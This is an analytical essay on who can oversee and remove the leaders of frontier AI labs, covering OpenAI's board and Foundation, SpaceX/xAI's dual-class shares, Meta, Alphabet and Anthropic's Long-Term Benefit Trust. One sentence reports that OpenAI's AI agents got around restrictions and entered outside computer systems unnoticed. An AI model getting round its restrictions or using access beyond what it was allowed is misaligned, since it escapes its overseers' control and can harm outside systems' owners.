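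The theory of friendly boards fits this record only loosely. It predicts that a chief executive will tell a friendly board more, but the launch of ChatGPT came when the board posed little threat to Altman. Sutskever testified that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but that this was not feasible until several directors left and the majority was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". ChatGPT came out before those departures. The theory can still explain this if Altman expected no useful advice from the outside directors, because even a small risk of interference would then outweigh the benefit of telling them. But haste or a sincere belief that the launch was unimportant would explain the omission just as well.

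### How Sutskever compiled his memos

The directors' later evidence against Altman came largely from two of his executives. Sutskever first spoke to the three independent directors. One of them, most likely Adam D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots, and Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo. It began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

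Sutskever sent the memo about Altman by a form of disappearing email because he was worried that it would leak. When Musk's lawyer asked what he thought would happen if it did, Sutskever called it "a generalized concern". His choice is understandable for someone accusing his own boss, but disappearing messages also make it harder for the recipients to go back and check the evidence.

Sutskever wanted to build a picture from many small pieces of evidence. The screenshots he got from Murati included her written review of Altman and texts between Altman and Brockman. Some of the memo drew on Sutskever's own experience. He said, for example, that Altman had told him and a colleague, Jakub, conflicting things about how the company would be run.

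Other parts of the memo had passed through several people. One was a claim about why Altman had left Y Combinator, the startup investment firm he once ran. Murati had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and repeated it to Sutskever, who never asked Lightcap about it. Murati was also the source of a claim about Brockman's departure from an earlier employer. Sutskever did not check that claim with Brockman, and he told OpenAI's lawyer that it hadn't occurred to him to do so.

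Sutskever had also not checked one of the memo's most serious safety allegations. Under a heading about lying, he described a dispute over what Altman had told Murati about whether Jason Kwon, a senior executive, thought a model called GPT-4 Turbo should go to the Deployment Safety Board. This appears to be the episode that Murati later described under oath. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the safety board had reviewed the model. He testified that he had thought he knew whether Altman supported a review, but realised in hindsight that he did not. Murati's testimony is better evidence on this point than the memo because she was recounting her own conversation with Altman.

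The memo named several people the directors might want to interview. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had followed up on his suggestions, and he did not recall discussing this with the other directors. He now calls second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation". When the lawyer asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no.

Murati's trial testimony supports part of the memo's general complaint. Khaleej Times (2026) reported her saying she was concerned that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another. The testimony is useful, but Murati had also supplied most of the memo's material. The directors had come to depend less on Altman for information partly by depending on Murati, and they needed to hear from other people who had been present. Whether they had enough evidence to dismiss him is a separate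 question.

### The New Yorker investigation and Altman's investments

In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based partly on memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes Farrow and Marantz describing the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Some directors saw the memos as proof that Altman could not be trusted with his role.

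Sutskever and Amodei both lead competitors of OpenAI, but they compiled their memos before they left to found those companies, so present-day rivalry can't fully explain what they wrote. Amodei's material also suggests that complaints about Altman did not begin with Murati. Publication doesn't make the second-hand parts of Sutskever's memo any more reliable. In *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, a podcast about the article, Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discussed possible fraud, safety and national security, and ended by asking whether any of the legal issues could stop OpenAI or change its course.

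Altman's investments are easier to assess, because they involve contracts and shareholdings as well as private conversations. Public companies typically bar top executives from holding large stakes in outside ventures and pay them partly in shares so that the executives benefit when the company does well. Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI and received a salary of $66,000 in 2024. While running Y Combinator, he built a personal portfolio of hundreds of startups, some of which have since signed lucrative deals with OpenAI.

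The best-documented conflict concerns Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman has held shares since 2014. He invested $375 million in it in 2021. According to the Journal's unnamed sources, he later proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion at a valuation of about $35 billion, more than six times its valuation in January 2025. Some OpenAI employees were uneasy about the proposal, and staff who considered it had doubts about Helion's technology.

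OpenAI refused to invest, which suggests it could turn down its chief executive even when his own fortune was at stake. But it signed a contract for the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035. Helion has cited the contract in talks with investors, and a successful funding round would raise the value of Altman's stake. Altman was recused from company decisions about Helion. He left Helion's board in March 2026, saying it was difficult to sit on both boards while the companies explored working together.

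Recusal is only a partial safeguard. A chief executive who leaves the room for the decision may still have proposed the deal, and the employees who assess it know whose idea it was. Some OpenAI staff avoided a Slack channel about the Helion investment because they feared their comments might end up in court. Nobody had to silence them, but directors who later wanted to know what they had thought would find less in writing.

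There are similar questions about two other companies. Altman proposed that OpenAI buy or take control of Stoke Space, a rocket maker in which his husband had invested through what is now the family office. OpenAI also invested in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company that Altman helped start. He sits on its board but owns no shares in it, according to his spokesperson.

Directors may know about an investment that the public doesn't. OpenAI's current board may have had full information about all three companies, but outsiders can't tell because the board has never published the details of its conflict policy. They don't know whether Altman must disclose his family's holdings or who decides when he has to step aside. Taylor, the chairman, has said he sees every day why Altman is "uniquely qualified" to lead the company.

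### Channels that bypass the chief executive

A board can get information from sources other than the chief executive. It can hire its own staff, speak to employees directly, use independent auditors or commission outside tests. Each would help uncover a different kind of omission, but a determined chief executive could obstruct each to some degree.

Directors can employ a lawyer, an investigator or a technical adviser who reports only to them. With access to the company's release schedule, such an employee could have told OpenAI's directors that ChatGPT was coming. A chief executive can make the job useless by controlling its budget or deciding which meetings the employee may attend and which files they may read. The board can prevent this by setting the pay and access rights itself. The chief executive could still move sensitive discussions to where the employee would not see them, but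 would need other people to cooperate.

Direct access to employees worked at least in part at OpenAI, where Sutskever and Murati gave the independent directors information about Altman. Chief executives cannot stop all such conversations, but their influence over promotions and dismissals can make employees afraid to have them. Sutskever's memo included an allegation of "subtle retaliation" against Murati for her feedback. Another employee, Diane Yoon, had been present for meetings between Murati and Altman, but Sutskever did not speak to her about the events. Regular private interviews with many employees would offer more protection than a single secret source, because they would make it harder to identify whoever had raised a concern and would let directors compare accounts.

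An independent auditor can examine contracts and ownership records without relying on the chief executive's description of them, which would help with questions such as who owned the startup fund. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law passed after the energy company Enron collapsed, also requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial statements. Adams and Ferreira expect such rules to narrow the gap between what managers and directors know.

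A chief executive who chooses the auditor can replace a troublesome one, so an audit committee with no ties to management should choose the auditor instead. Adams and Ferreira's model suggests that this committee should be fully independent and should not also advise the chief executive. Even a good auditor of OpenAI would have no automatic right to inspect the Altman family office, though it could inspect OpenAI's payments to a startup. A financial audit also does not show whether an AI model is safe.

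**Outside evaluators.** Outside specialists can test what a model can do and could give the board a second opinion on the safety information that managers provide. This is the easiest of the four channels for a chief executive to close, because the evaluators need the company's permission to use the model. The chief executive may be able to choose a friendly evaluator, allow too little time for testing, supply an older version or end the contract. A board can make this harder by signing the contract itself and receiving the results directly. The evaluators would also need a complete list of the company's models, including those used only internally, but the people who could write that list normally work for the chief executive.

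## Can a founder with majority votes be removed?

Nobody inside a company can permanently remove a founder who holds most of the shareholder votes, unless the founder agrees. At most such companies, the board can dismiss the founder as chief executive, but the founder can then replace the board. At SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI laboratory xAI, the directors can't dismiss Elon Musk at all without his consent.

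### How ten-vote shares work

Founders usually get their majority from dual-class shares, which give some shareholders more votes per share than others. Typically, the public buys class A shares with one vote each, while the founder and early backers keep class B shares with ten.

Suppose a company has 100 shares. Maria, its founder, owns 20 class B shares, which carry ten votes each, and the public owns 80 class A shares, which carry one vote each. Maria owns a fifth of the company but has 200 of the 280 votes, or 71 per cent.

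If a founder owns a fraction *e* of the shares, all of them class B with ten votes each, and everyone else holds class A shares with one vote each, the founder's share of the votes is 10*e* ÷ (10*e* + 1 − *e*). The founder has a majority once *e* exceeds 1/11, or about 9.1 per cent. A founder can therefore bear less than a tenth of shareholders' losses from a bad decision and still win every vote on it.

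Class B shares generally turn into class A shares when their owner sells them. Maria could sell half her stake and still have 100 votes against the public's 90. Her share of the votes also rises when other class B holders sell. If an early investor held 20 of the other 80 shares as class B, Maria would start with only 200 of 460 votes, or 43 per cent. Once the investor sold those shares, Maria would have 71 per cent without buying any. Something similar happened at Meta, according to Wang and Binnie of Reuters. Several early holders had extra votes when the company listed as Facebook in 2012, and voting power became concentrated as they sold.

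### Why the board's power becomes empty

Maria's directors can vote to dismiss her as chief executive. She can then use her majority to vote them out and elect new directors, who can reappoint her. If the company's rules let shareholders act by written consent, she can replace the directors just by signing a document. The directors know this, so they have little reason to try.

Dismissing the founder would still give the directors a few days or weeks to publish their reasons, preserve evidence and speak to regulators. They might also try to change the company's rules. At Fermi, an AI infrastructure company, the ousted chief executive is disputing a bylaw amendment in court. *Texas Biz Court Skeptical Of Ex-Fermi CEO's Bylaw Argument* (Brewer, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a Texas judge pressed him on whether the company had the right to amend its bylaws after firing him. But a founder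 with a secure majority can usually outlast these efforts. Maria could use her own shares to get her job back, without the help from staff and Microsoft that Sam Altman needed at OpenAI in 2023.

### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX bought xAI, which develops the Grok models, in February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In June, SpaceX held the largest initial public offering in history. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, it has no nonprofit parent or trust above it. Musk is its chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman.

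SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft of the prospectus for investors, puts Musk's share of the votes after the offering at about 82 per cent. (A table in the same document gives 84.4 per cent because it counts options he has not yet exercised.) On the prospectus's share counts, he owns about 46 per cent of the shares. These include 1.3 billion restricted shares, which he can already vote but must meet performance and other conditions to keep. They carry about a fifth of all the votes.

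Musk could control the board even without this overall majority. Class B holders vote separately to elect 51 per cent of the directors, rounded up, which would mean six on a board of ten. They keep this right as long as a single class B share exists. SpaceX can issue new class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain related entities, and other people own few of the existing ones. If those other holders kept their shares while Musk sold most of his, he could hold a majority of class B with less than 4 per cent of the company. He would then have about a fifth of the overall votes and still choose most of the board.

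SpaceX's charter also allows only the class B holders, by a majority of their votes, to remove Musk as chief executive, as chairman or from the board. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), investors pointed out that "as a mathematical matter" he can lose his job only by voting against himself. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, told Wang and Binnie that the provision "is not common." He explained that the board usually makes this decision, and controlling shareholders rely on their power to replace the board.

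The clause prevents SpaceX's directors from removing Musk first and defending the decision afterwards. Musk could replace a hostile board even without the clause, but a dismissal could stand until he did. The directors could still refuse to approve a particular plan, though Musk could then replace most of them by written consent, the method that OpenAI's directors used against Altman.

SpaceX is also a controlled company, meaning a listed company in which one holder or group has a majority of the votes for electing directors. Nasdaq does not require such companies to have a majority of independent directors or fully independent committees on pay and board nominations. SpaceX told investors it would use some of these exemptions.

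The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors, asked Musk and SpaceX's board for stronger safeguards, including an independent chair or a lead independent director, in its letter *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). The Council's policy is that a lead director should approve what information goes to the board, which would address the chief executive's control over what directors know. However, Musk could vote that director out too.

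### Limits on lawsuits

Shareholders who can't outvote a founder can sometimes bring a derivative suit, in which they sue on the company's behalf, usually over harm that its directors or executives have done to it. A Texas law passed in 2025 lets listed companies set a minimum stake for bringing such suits, of up to 3 per cent of the shares. SpaceX chose the full 3 per cent, which was worth about $53 billion at the offering price. Shareholders may combine their holdings to reach the minimum. Of the executives, directors and large investors whom SpaceX lists, only Musk and Antonio Gracias are linked to stakes that big. Gracias is a SpaceX director, and his investment firm's funds hold the shares linked to him.

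A shareholder who meets this threshold must also prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's powers. A reckless but lawful decision to release a dangerous AI model would probably not qualify.

SpaceX's bylaws send nearly all shareholder disputes to the Texas Business Court, with arbitration in Houston as a fallback. Shareholders give up jury trials and must sue individually. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX’s Novel Shareholder Dispute-Resolution Bylaws Could Have Far-Reaching Implications* suggests that the ban on class actions may matter more than the arbitration rule. SpaceX warns that an individual claim could cost more than the shareholder stands to recover.

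Courts may strike down some of these restrictions. Supreme Court decisions support bans on class actions in arbitration, but SpaceX also bans them in court, and Consumer Finance Monitor treats that ban as a different legal question. Lawyers expect challenges, according to Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*. The 3 per cent threshold looks safer, because a federal court has already enforced a similar rule at another Texas company.

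Even a successful lawsuit would be more likely to win money than to remove Musk. But lawsuits also make information public, as Musk's own suit against OpenAI did. If a SpaceX dispute went to arbitration, less might become public, because anyone who challenged the result in court would have to file documents under seal as far as the law allowed.

### Musk's own test

Musk has said that Tesla's shareholders should be able to remove him. Tesla has one class of shares, and he owned about 13 per cent of them in July 2025, when he told investors he was worried that activist shareholders could easily oust him (Fortune, 2025). He had earlier suggested that he should have about 25 per cent of the votes. He wanted more control, but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy" (Futurism, *Tes-La-La Land*). That October he again told investors that they should be able to fire him if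 he went "insane" (Bloomberg, *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan*, 2025).

SpaceX fails this test because if Musk did "go crazy", he would have to recognise it and vote himself out. He was talking about Tesla, and a founder can reasonably accept different terms at different companies. However, the danger he described, a change in his own mind, would affect every company he runs.

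Tesla's shareholders may not keep their power to remove Musk. In October 2026 SpaceX confirmed that its board had formed a committee to consider merging with Tesla, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. If the combined company kept SpaceX's charter, he would be as secure there as he is at SpaceX, though the two boards could agree on other terms.

### Meta and Alphabet

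Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, also build frontier AI models and have shares that carry ten votes each. Their figures below are approximate and date from 2025, so later share sales or gifts may have changed them slightly.

| Company | Main voting power | Share of votes | Share of equity | Who can dismiss the chief executive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, June 2026 | Elon Musk, chief executive | 82% | 46% | Class B holders, which in practice means Musk |
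| Meta, 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive | 61% | 14% | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace |
| Alphabet, 2025 | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, founders and directors | 52% together | 12% together | The board, which Page and Brin can replace if they agree |
| Tesla, July 2025 | Elon Musk, chief executive | 13% | 13% | The board, which shareholders elect with one vote per share |

Zuckerberg is in Maria's position. Meta's directors could dismiss him, but he has the votes to replace them. His voting majority is smaller than Musk's, but his stake is much smaller, so the gap between his votes and his financial risk is wider.

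At Alphabet, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the votes but do not run the company. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has no controlling stake, so the board can remove him and the founders can use their votes to uphold the decision. Neither founder has a majority alone, so if they disagreed, other shareholders could decide the outcome. When they agree, nobody in the company can overrule them. Alphabet can also issue class C shares, which carry no votes, to employees or for acquisitions without weakening the founders' control.

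### The case for founder control

Founders have good reasons to want protection from shareholders. Investors who plan to sell within a year may object to research that will take ten years. Mint notes that Tesla has faced many shareholder lawsuits and calls for Musk's dismissal. SpaceX tells investors that its AI business may fund long-term projects even when other uses of the money would bring more short-term gain. The same protection could help with safety. Testing a model can be expensive and delay its release, and a founder with a majority of the votes can refuse to cut the tests short when investors complain. The founder can also block a hostile buyer who wants the laboratory's technology without its safety commitments.

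Some evidence suggests that investors do well under founder control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports figures compiled by the finance professor Jay Ritter. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Even the Council of Institutional Investors accepts that founder-led companies can create substantial value, though it believes unequal votes reduce value in the longer term.

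Ritter's figures don't show that the share structure caused the better returns. Investors may accept weak voting rights only from companies they already expect to do well. Three-year returns also reveal little about whether a founder would handle a dangerous technology responsibly, since the worst decisions might be profitable until something went wrong.

The safety argument for founder control also depends on who the founder is. A founder who can refuse to cut safety spending can also choose to cut it, and shareholders who object can only sell their shares. The founder's priorities may also change over a career of several decades.

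A company does not need an irremovable chief executive to protect itself from hostile buyers either. SpaceX's class B holders already have a separate vote on certain mergers and sales, so Musk could block such a deal even if the directors were free to dismiss him. A company could give its founder a veto over takeovers while letting independent directors with fixed terms remove the founder for serious misconduct. The founder would lose some security, but a short-term investor or hostile buyer would gain little.

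Defenders of founders can reply, with good reason, that ordinary shareholders would be poor guardians of AI safety. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, investors pressed for his return. Under one share, one vote, shareholders might quickly remove a founder who lost money and keep one who took profitable risks with other people's safety. The Council's preferred reforms would not solve this problem. It wants a single class of shares or, failing that, extra votes that expire within seven years unless each class of shareholders agrees to extend them. At SpaceX they would expire by 2033, which may be too late if AI becomes dangerous sooner.

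This reply is a good reason not to rely on shareholders, but it does not justify making the founder impossible to remove, because a founder can be a poor guardian too.

### What can still restrain the founder

Public authorities can restrain a founder whom shareholders can't. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, and a company's charter can't protect a founder from prison. But a criminal case usually comes after the harm. It also requires proof of a crime, and some of the most dangerous decisions at an AI laboratory may be legal. A convicted founder might also keep the shares and use them to choose a successor.

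Regulators can act on weaker evidence than prosecutors need. In 2018 Musk settled a case with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, over his statements about taking Tesla private. He gave up Tesla's chairmanship for three years but remained chief executive. SpaceX also needs government licences for its launches and for radio spectrum, which gives officials more leverage than they have over most AI companies. But they would struggle to justify withholding a launch licence because of something xAI had done, and Musk's political ties, including his time as a senior adviser to the US president, could make them reluctant to try.

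SpaceX's **lenders** are in a weak position to demand a new chief executive. The company had about $29 billion of long-term debt in March 2026, but it expected the share offering to leave it with about $90 billion in cash, enough to repay all of that debt. Lenders might gain influence later if the AI business kept losing money and SpaceX had to borrow again, because a company that depends on loans may have to accept its lenders' conditions.

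**Customers.** Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX and could in principle take its business elsewhere. Losing a large customer would hurt SpaceX, but customers mostly judge the services they buy. They may know nothing about a model the company keeps for internal use, and a founder who wanted such a model for his own purposes would not need customers for it.

**Resignations.** No key employee at SpaceX has a contract requiring them to stay for a fixed term, and the company warns investors that staff departures and leadership turnover could hurt its AI business. A mass resignation could do serious damage, as the threat of one did at OpenAI. But OpenAI's staff wanted a chief executive back, and its directors had the power to agree. If SpaceX's engineers demanded Musk's removal, the directors could not grant it, so the engineers would have to persuade Musk himself.

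## Can a nonprofit parent or a trust stand above the founders?

A nonprofit or a trust can have legal authority over a company's leaders, as those at OpenAI and Anthropic do. The OpenAI Foundation can remove every director of OpenAI's commercial company, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. Either could appoint new directors who would dismiss the chief executive, though neither is known to have tried this under its present rules. Each also has a weakness, since many of the Foundation's directors sit on the board they supervise, and Anthropic's founders may be able to overrule the Trust if employees vote with them.

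The strength of a nonprofit parent or trust depends on who appoints its directors or trustees, whether it can remove the chief executive, what it learns about the company, who can change its powers, and whether it has ever used them against the leadership.

### OpenAI after October 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation. Stokel-Walker reports that the Foundation owns 26 per cent of the new company. That stake would normally be too small to choose a board, but the Foundation has control through a separate power over board seats. The other owners hold nearly three-quarters of the shares but can't vote the directors out, so they couldn't use their votes to keep a chief executive who had lost the Foundation's support.

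State attorneys general supervise charities in the United States. OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so officials in both states reviewed the reorganisation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object, on conditions that OpenAI accepted in a memorandum dated 27 October 2025. The memorandum confirms the Foundation's right to choose the directors. It also gives the Safety and Security Committee a veto over releases and the power to demand changes to safety procedures. On questions of safety and security, the commercial company's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits.

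Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, completed her review at about the same time. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, chairs the committee. He sits only on the Foundation's board but may observe the commercial board's meetings.

These conditions limit a chief executive's power to rewrite the rules. Sam Altman can't cancel the Foundation's rights by changing a company policy, because OpenAI has promised a public official that it will keep them. The law professor Ellen Aprill considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants.

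OpenAI could still ask the attorneys general to renegotiate their conditions. A scholar interviewed by Fortune (2026) said he wouldn't be surprised if it did, because its structure made it hard to list its shares at a reasonable valuation. "Sam Altman seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants," he added. The officials could refuse, but his prediction is plausible because a stock market listing would give employees and investors a strong reason to want the conditions relaxed.

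### Two boards with many of the same people

The Foundation's board fills its own vacancies. It developed from the board that Altman and his backers helped negotiate in November 2023, so the chief executive had some influence over the choice of people who now supervise him, though he did not appoint them.

A director who sits on both boards learns about products, contracts and budgets that an outsider might never hear of. But the same person may approve a plan as a commercial director and later have to judge it as a director of the charity, and few people are eager to find fault with their own decisions. Aprill is concerned about money, telling Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

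The Foundation added a more independent director in September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined its board and the Safety and Security Committee. While working at OpenAI, Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training language models on people's judgements. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies whether AI models could threaten the people who make them. He attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer.

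In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He also said that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

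Christiano's appointment makes it harder to argue that OpenAI chooses only friendly overseers. But he has only one vote on the Foundation's board, and he also advises the US government on AI. He will stay out of the government's work on OpenAI and its evaluations of models, according to Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*.

### Who decides whether OpenAI releases a model?

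Altman or his designate normally makes the release decision, and the Safety and Security Committee can then intervene. Cadena 3, drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, makes the stronger claim that the committee has the final decision on new models.

Both descriptions could be accurate, since a committee that can halt any release has the final say if it chooses to use that power. If every release needed the committee's approval, a model would stay unreleased until the members were satisfied. If Altman's decision stands unless the committee objects, a model is released when the committee does nothing, even if its members were badly informed or short of time. Stokel-Walker's account fits the second arrangement.

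There is no public record of the committee halting a release against Altman's wishes. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents got around restrictions and entered outside computer systems without the company's researchers knowing. OpenAI released its Astra model in early September, and when Christiano joined the following week, Kolter had not publicly commented on these incidents. He may have pressed for changes in private, but outsiders can't tell whether a committee that stays quiet is working, which makes it hard for them to judge OpenAI by Christiano's standard.

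### How the Foundation could dismiss Altman

As a hypothetical example, suppose the commercial board has seven directors, including Altman, and all seven also sit on the Foundation's board with Kolter and Christiano. The two extra seats matter because Kolter and Christiano would be the only Foundation directors who don't also sit on the commercial board.

Three of the seven directors decide that Altman should go. He refuses to resign, and he and the other three defeat the proposal four to three. The three critics then take the matter to the Foundation's board. Kolter and Christiano support them, which gives them five votes out of nine. The Foundation removes Altman's supporters from the commercial board and appoints replacements, and the new board dismisses him.

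Altman would have no legal way to reverse this. Even a large shareholding would not let him choose directors. If the Foundation's board had the same seven members as the commercial board, the critics would lose the same vote twice. Two independent members can therefore decide a close dispute, although they can do nothing if the other seven all support the chief executive.

The harder part would come after the vote, when staff, investors and rivals could apply the same pressure as in 2023. The attorneys general's conditions protect the Foundation's powers, but they don't oblige its directors to stay and use them. A future board could give way and resign, as the old one did, without breaking the conditions.

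The Foundation also has a financial reason to hesitate. It owns 26 per cent of OpenAI, so it would lose $26 billion for every $100 billion that dismissing Altman took off the company's value. That money is meant for charity, so a conscientious director might worry about losing it even without any loyalty to Altman.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to settle who should choose the company's directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company and experience in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. The Trust holds the only Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, according to the prospectus Anthropic filed before its stock market listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).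 The share earns no money and carries no vote on ordinary shareholder business.

The Trust was slow to use its full power. TIME reported in May 2024 that the Trust would gain the right to choose three of the five directors that November. But the directors it chose did not form a majority until 14 April 2026, according to the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston. That majority ended in May, when Jay Kreps, one of the four directors the Trust had chosen, resigned.

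His seat was still empty in early October, when *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by a blogger called loops (2026), described the board. Three of the six remaining directors came from the Trust and three from shareholders. For more than four months, then, the Trust had a right to a majority but did not have one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive whom the Trust was supposed to help supervise, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

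Anthropic's executives chose the first five trustees. They included Christiano, who left before joining the US government's AI Safety Institute in April 2024. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. By October 2026 the chairman was Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. The other three were the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. The fifth place was vacant.

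Anthropic says the Trust itself appointed Bernanke, so the founders' direct role in choosing trustees appears to have ended. The founders may still have some indirect influence, because people tend to choose successors they agree with. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier calls relying on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

Another criticism is about the trustees' expertise. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, says the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The four trustees' backgrounds support his view. Bernanke and Fontaine have extensive experience with institutions under pressure, but a dispute over a dangerous model may depend on technical evidence that none of the four has spent a career assessing. The trustees could hire advisers, but they would first need to know that there was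 something to ask about.

Anthropic says the Trust gets advance notice of "actions that could significantly alter the corporation or its business". According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. This notice would help the trustees stop the founders from selling the company's technology, but it might not cover an ordinary release or a risky model that Anthropic used only internally. To learn about those, the trustees depend on the directors they appoint, who depend on Amodei and his staff.

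The Trust is not publicly known to have removed a director or opposed Amodei on an important decision. That may reflect agreement, private persuasion or weak oversight, and the public record doesn't show which.

### What the founders control

Anthropic's seven founders gained their own block of votes just before the listing. In September 2026 the company asked shareholders to approve a structure that would give the founders collective control of most votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. A company called Founder LLC now holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters however many new shares Anthropic issues.

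This share decides who fills three board seats but doesn't vote on the Trust's four. Two of the three belong to Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president and the chair of its board. Before the listing, holders of preferred stock, the shares that early investors usually buy, had elected one director. The new structure thus moved power from investors to the founders, while the Trust kept its four seats.

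The founders can keep this control while owning very little of the company. According to figures published by Financial Express, they have about 1.7 billion Class A shares in total, including some options and shares that Amodei can vote on behalf of others. That is roughly a tenth of Anthropic, judging by Lichtenberg's figure of about 5 per cent for a separate block of 847 million shares. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake, which would leave the seven with about 2 per cent of the company and the same 50.1 per cent of the vote.

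Amodei doesn't control the Class F share alone. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four can decide, as Protos points out. He and his sister would need the votes of two more founders. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share generally follows the votes of Class A holders. Suppose three founders support a candidate for the board, three oppose her and one abstains, while Class A votes split 60 to 40 in her favour. The Class F share would then split 60 to 40 as well, so the other shareholders would make the choice.

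A founder can lose a place in Founder LLC by quitting Anthropic, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the share for nothing. Class A holders would then elect three directors, and the Trust would still elect four.

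Anthropic, like SpaceX, is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, but its status comes from the Trust's right to elect most of the directors rather than from a founder's votes, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. The Trust was created to restrain the founders, but its right to elect directors also exempts the company from some of the usual rules on independence.

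Anthropic expects to use the exemption narrowly. Most of its directors are independent, as are all the members of its audit and pay committees. But the exemption lets Daniela Amodei sit on the nominations and governance committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Such committees usually propose candidates for the board, so a founder can influence the search for new directors as well as the vote on them.

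### Who can change the Trust?

Critics have long worried that shareholders could abolish the Trust. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* said that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or cancel it, and that Anthropic had neither published the details nor shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In June 2026 Fortune described a law paper that also pointed to a power of this kind, which a supermajority of investors could use.

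According to Longterm Wiki's *Source Check* (2026), an earlier version of Anthropic's charter allowed the Trust to be changed with the support of either the holders of 75 per cent of the founders' voting stock or 85 per cent of all voting power. An AI model carried out this check, so the figures deserve some caution. According to loops, shareholders could not convert the Class T share into ordinary stock under the charter without the Trust's consent, so any power to dissolve the Trust had to be in the Trust's own agreement, which was unpublished in early October.

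Since the listing, the founders have held 50.1 per cent of general votes, so outside investors can't reach a supermajority in such a vote without them. If an 85 per cent rule applied to the new structure, the founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70 per cent of everyone else's votes.

Mowshowitz sees an easier route, concluding from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. The employees receive Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters. Stokel-Walker emphasises that the structure is hard to change because several groups have to agree. Both may be right. The employees' agreement would be hard to get if they were divided, but easy if nearly all of them supported the founders, as nearly all of OpenAI's staff supported Altman in 2023.

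### How the Trust could dismiss Amodei

Suppose the Trust has filled all its board seats, and its four directors decide that Amodei must leave. He refuses, and his sister and the third shareholder-elected director support him.

1. The trustees can't dismiss Amodei themselves. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, they can only act by choosing directors.
2. The board votes, and the Trust's four directors win by four votes to three without any founder's support.
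3. If one of the four loses heart before the vote, the trustees can remove that director and elect another.
4. Four founders use the Class F share to fight back. They can keep Amodei and his sister on the board, but they can't touch the four directors who dismissed him.
5. The founders then try to change the Trust. On Mowshowitz's reading, they would need the employees' votes.

Maria, the invented founder with ten-vote shares, could reverse her dismissal at step 4 by electing a new board. Amodei could not do this, so the Trust is a real restriction on him, and a much stronger one than any Musk faces at SpaceX.

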